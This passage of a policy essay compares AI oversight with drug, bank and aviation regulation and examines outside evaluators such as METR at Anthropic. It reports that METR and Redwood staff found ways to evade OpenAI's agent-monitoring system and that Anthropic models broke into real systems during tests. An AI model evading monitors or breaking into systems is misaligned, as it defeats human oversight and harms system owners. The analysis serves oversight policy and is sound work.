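Kelsey could keep a drug off the market, and the bank supervisors could withhold the passing result that banks needed to keep investors. Both could harm a company's business without first winning a court case. MMS could withhold permits but lacked the knowledge to use that power, which suggests that legal power helps an agency only if its staff can give a good reason for a refusal.

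The EU's AI Office can deny developers access to the European market, and the UK institute has no comparable power. But unlike the FDA, the office bears the burden of proof, since it must find a serious concern before it orders a developer to reduce a systemic risk. With 36 evaluators, it will often be in Kelsey's position before 1962, when a company won if the staff ran out of time.

Even a weak power to pause would be worth having. Kelsey could only call an application incomplete, and that was enough. A comparable rule for AI would let an overseer stop the review clock once or twice when a developer hasn't supplied specified information, such as results from a version of the model without safeguards. The overseer would have to prove only that the information was missing, not that the model was dangerous. Limiting the number of pauses would keep officials from using missing paperwork to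 block a model indefinitely.

### Independent figures

The bank supervisors made their own loss estimates, while European supervisors mostly checked the banks' figures. The FDA falls in between, because companies run and pay for the trials, but its reviewers see the underlying data, can demand another trial, and can reanalyze the results themselves. A regulator therefore needs enough raw data and skill to be able to reach a different answer from the company's, but it doesn't have to collect all the data itself.

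AI testers have an advantage over drug regulators. A drug trial takes years and thousands of patients, but an institute with access to a model and enough computing power can run its own tests within days. The UK institute already does more of its own testing than the FDA does. Its weakness is that an AI company can decline to provide its model, whereas a drug company that declines to provide data can't sell the drug.

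### Careers and publicity

Kelsey's stubbornness made her career. President Kennedy gave her the highest award for federal civilian service, and she worked at the FDA until she was 90. MMS inspectors had different incentives. In May 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that one of them had inspected a company four times while negotiating a job with it, and had found no violations.

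AI evaluators on short contracts face a similar temptation. Requiring them to wait a year or two before joining a company they have tested might help, but in such a small field it would also discourage good people from joining an institute. It might work better to make finding flaws good for an evaluator's career. If institutes published each flaw under the name of the person who found it, after the developer had fixed it, the finding would help that person get a job in industry even if it had embarrassed the developer.

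Publishing results makes it harder for officials to suppress a finding, but publishing before a remedy is in place can do harm. GAO reports a worry that disclosing a bank's weakness could start a run on the bank if no public money was available to support it. Disclosing an unfixed flaw in an AI model could likewise help attackers. The Treasury's support solved this problem for the banks, and the AI equivalent is a power to make a company suspend or restrict the model until it has fixed the flaw. Without that power, the overseer has to choose between warning the public and keeping the flaw secret from attackers.

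### A product that keeps changing

Drug regulators judged products that stayed the same. The chemical in a thalidomide tablet, for example, did not change between 1957 and 1961. The bank supervisors had to judge companies that changed daily, so they tested each bank's assets as they stood on 31 December 2008 and ignored new business. An AI overseer could similarly assess one version of a model and require the developer to report later changes. But it couldn't take 19 months, the average length of a drug review in 2001, because open-weight models now match a frontier model's hacking skills within four to seven months.

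The bank tests took about ten weeks, which is fast enough to be useful. An AI overseer could borrow their design and test all the leading developers at once on the same scenarios, perhaps twice a year. It might suppose that a thief has stolen a model's weights, or that an agent has gained unauthorized internet access, and ask how much damage would follow and how quickly the company would notice. The tests would also cover models that companies use only in-house. Models would still need testing before release, since a dangerous one could appear a week after the last round.

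The bank supervisors could express every loss in dollars, and they had records of loan losses going back to 1921. Nobody can add up a model's skill at hacking and its willingness to deceive, and the record of serious AI incidents is short and incomplete. But the supervisors' 4 percent threshold was also a matter of judgment, chosen for a single test in an emergency. It worked because it was the same for every bank and investors found it demanding enough. AI overseers could set a few such thresholds now. For example, they could limit the share of attempts in which a model completes a simulated attack on a company network with its safeguards on. They could then revise the thresholds as incidents show where they were wrong.

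## Can oversight capability be bought from outside government?

Drug and bank regulators relied on companies for data but had their own staff judge it. In aviation, the US government also let manufacturers' employees do much of the judging. A government short of AI specialists could do the same, hire contractors, license private auditors or rely on nonprofit evaluators. Any of these would be quicker than building a large public body, but a government that delegates too much of the work may lose the ability to tell whether it is done well.

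### How Boeing's employees came to certify Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to confirm that a new aircraft design meets its safety rules before airlines can carry passengers in it. Since the 1950s, Congress has let the agency delegate some of this work. An engineer employed and paid by the manufacturer may check part of a design against the rules and sign off on it for the FAA. The FAA used to appoint these engineers itself, but under an arrangement that Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose and managed them. About 1,500 Boeing employees came to hold this authority, and an FAA office of a little over 40 people supervised them.

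Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX, an update of a much older aircraft. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down if that sensor indicated the nose was too high. False readings triggered it repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The inspector general of the Transportation Department reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by late 2016. Boeing had made the plane's MCAS flight-control software about four times as powerful as in its first design. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key engineers responsible for the certification did not. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had "inadequate awareness of the MCAS function"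 and so couldn't independently judge whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew about the session, but the company didn't tell the agency the result. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of employees with this authority said they had perceived undue pressure.

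Better information wouldn't have been enough, though. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

### The case for delegation

Delegation had a good record before the MAX. In the ten years before the second crash, accidents on large US airlines killed one passenger, and those airlines flew aircraft that company employees had helped to certify. In January 2020 an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary called the delegation system effective and advised against dismantling it. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all the work inside government would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

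This is a good argument for delegating familiar work. Engineers have decades of experience with doors and seats, the rules on them are detailed, and an employee who approved a bad one would risk being found out. MCAS was new, and its danger depended on an assumption about how pilots behave. Boeing had also presented it as a minor addition, so the FAA had little reason to look closely. For delegation to work, the regulator must therefore be able to recognize which parts of a design are new, and most of what matters in a frontier model is new.

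Congress changed the system in December 2020. Under the new law, the FAA approves each company employee who will act on its behalf and assigns them an adviser from its staff. The agency must also examine new safety-critical features itself before it can delegate their review, and it can fine managers who pressure these employees.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had left out the bolts that held it in place. The fault was in manufacturing rather than design, so it doesn't show that the new law failed. But the FAA's head, Michael Whitaker, told senators that the agency's approach had been "too focused on paperwork audits" and had involved too few inspections. The FAA sent more inspectors to the factories. It had taken back the final safety check on each new MAX in 2019. In September 2025 it began sharing this work with Boeing, and the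 two now issue the safety certificates in alternate weeks. This keeps the FAA's inspectors in practice and lets them compare their results with Boeing's.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is the best-documented outside evaluator in AI. In the second half of 2026, it reviewed parts of Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is low.

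One review, published in October, concerned misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk of catastrophe, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

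In November METR published a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

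METR said a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised it. An index that combines many benchmark scores gave 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either the index had understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Readers can't settle such questions, because Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table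 of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because another expert might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report, and the company refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to the committee's chair, White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

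### What outsiders have changed

The public learned something through METR's access that it couldn't have learned from Anthropic alone. In August the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

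The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The timing suggests that METR may have influenced the announcement, but Anthropic could have been planning it anyway.

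The evidence from OpenAI is better. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks trying to get past OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, according to METR's *Updates*. They found several ways to avoid it, and also that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since announced that it monitors every such run for its most capable models.

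Preparing records for an outsider to read can also expose mistakes, even if the outsider finds nothing. In the summer, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' test sessions and found three cases in which a model had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some sessions, which contained a fourth break-in, and that staff noticed the omission only while they were assembling records for METR.

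Money is one reason a small nonprofit can do this. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, about seven times the US center's yearly appropriation. METR can also hire without civil service rules.

### Access on the company's terms

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR disclosed the ties itself, and they don't seem to have softened its reviews, since it has repeatedly criticized Anthropic's reasoning in public. In May, a METR review (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the text. But Gyges is right about authority, because an evaluator that the company can remove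 may embarrass it but can't force it to act.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had the same weakness. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn partway, so one that expected a bad result could have avoided it.

Anthropic has since offered better terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company was giving a METR team roughly the access its own employees have. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers now have company laptops and desks. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish. It can still demand redactions, but only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may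 say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms are much better than those of the November study, although "model architecture" could cover much of the evidence about how quickly models improve. Anthropic wrote the offer and could withdraw it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

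Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the work, though it thinks the money should come from a shared fund or from government once such funding exists. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's own criteria require evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of the company they evaluate, which Accenture hardly is. No standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or must report.

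### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the evaluator

Proposals to involve government differ mainly in how much control developers keep over their relationship with auditors. Transformer reports that the draft Great American AI Act would require companies to have an auditor licensed by the US center but wouldn't require them to follow the auditor's recommendations.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. The European Commission's AI Office already buys help directly. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety, mostly divided by type of risk. METR also lists the office among the bodies it assists.

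| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's certification staff | Boeing, with FAA approval of each person | Boeing | Boeing, or the FAA by withdrawing their authority |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors, while Anthropic supplies free computing | Anthropic, by ending access |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
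| Licensed auditors (draft Act) | Probably the developer, from a licensed list | Probably the developer | The developer, or the US center by withdrawing the license |
| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers, through opt-in fees | The clearinghouse |
| AI Office contracts | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission |

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked matters a great deal. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied 473 of these factories. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. For a random half of the factories, the researchers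 assigned the auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and remeasured a random sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories cut their pollution.

The experiment supports the clearinghouse over the draft Act, because a developer that can choose among licensed auditors will tend to choose a lenient one, as the factories did. But AI risk, unlike pollution, has no agreed measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about "auditing" before there is much to audit against. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make precise claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If the clearinghouse wrote its minimum standards for accrediting auditors now, it could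 make immature tests official and discourage auditors from trying better ones. It could avoid some of this by starting with standards of conduct on matters such as conflicts of interest, security and publishing evidence.

The opt-in fee is another weak point, because the developers with the most to hide have the least reason to join. The Federation also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and that Congress should therefore have the agencies oversee private auditors. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body under government oversight, so a president who wanted lenient audits could pressure whoever assigns the auditors.

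Direct contracts, like those of the AI Office, give government the most control. The office can use its legal powers to obtain documents and models and then pay specialists to examine them, so the evidence belongs to the office, not the company. But it is hard to find specialists who don't also depend on the developers. METR assists the AI Office, partners with the UK institute and has staff inside Anthropic, which the office may soon investigate. Few organizations could give the office a second opinion on METR's work.

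### What a government has to do itself

Someone in government has to decide what to buy. For the chemistry test that Scale AI built with the US center, officials picked the subject, and Scale organized the experts who wrote and reviewed the questions. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that the company could do the same in any field and give the government "a true governmentwide testing capacity". Scale probably could produce the questions, but a useful specification also includes the decision the test will inform, the model version, the computing power it may use, and the result that would count as a failure. If the contractor fills these in, it also chooses the assumptions, as Boeing did when it assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Contractors also have their own interests. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025.

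The buyer also has to recognize a poor test. All four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the partner's test environment was connected by mistake. A government that bought those evaluations would have needed someone who could examine the setup before the first run and ask how the partner knew the connection was off. Such a check takes much less work than building the tests, but nearly the same skill.

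Government staff should also repeat some of the contractor's work, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Suppose a contractor submits 100 results and 10 are wrong. If officials rerun 20 at random, they have about a 90 percent chance of catching at least one error. If only two are wrong, the chance falls to 36 percent, so rerunning a sample is a good way to catch careless or dishonest work but often misses rare mistakes. It also can't reveal that the test measures the wrong thing, because a faithful rerun would repeat the same fault. Officials need the questions, the logs and access to the model for these checks. A contractor may want to keep its questions as a trade secret, so the contract has to settle access at the start.

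This work would need only a small staff. Four specialists for each of five kinds of risk would make 20 people. At about $350,000 each, the rate IFP used for the US center, they would cost roughly $7 million a year, excluding computing. Such a small group couldn't also run a full program of tests, but it would have to do some original evaluations every year, because people who only read other people's reports gradually lose the ability to judge them. The FAA's alternate weeks at Boeing are a sensible model for this.

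The decision about whether the public should accept a risk has to stay with officials who answer to the public. An auditor can report that a model's safeguards failed in 3 attempts out of 100, but someone else has to decide whether that is acceptable. Under the draft Act, the developer would decide, since it could pay for the audit and ignore the advice. The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes shows that officials can decide badly even when they have the right number. But Congress could at least question them afterwards and change the law. The Commons committee that asked Anthropic for METR's evidence could only write to the company again.
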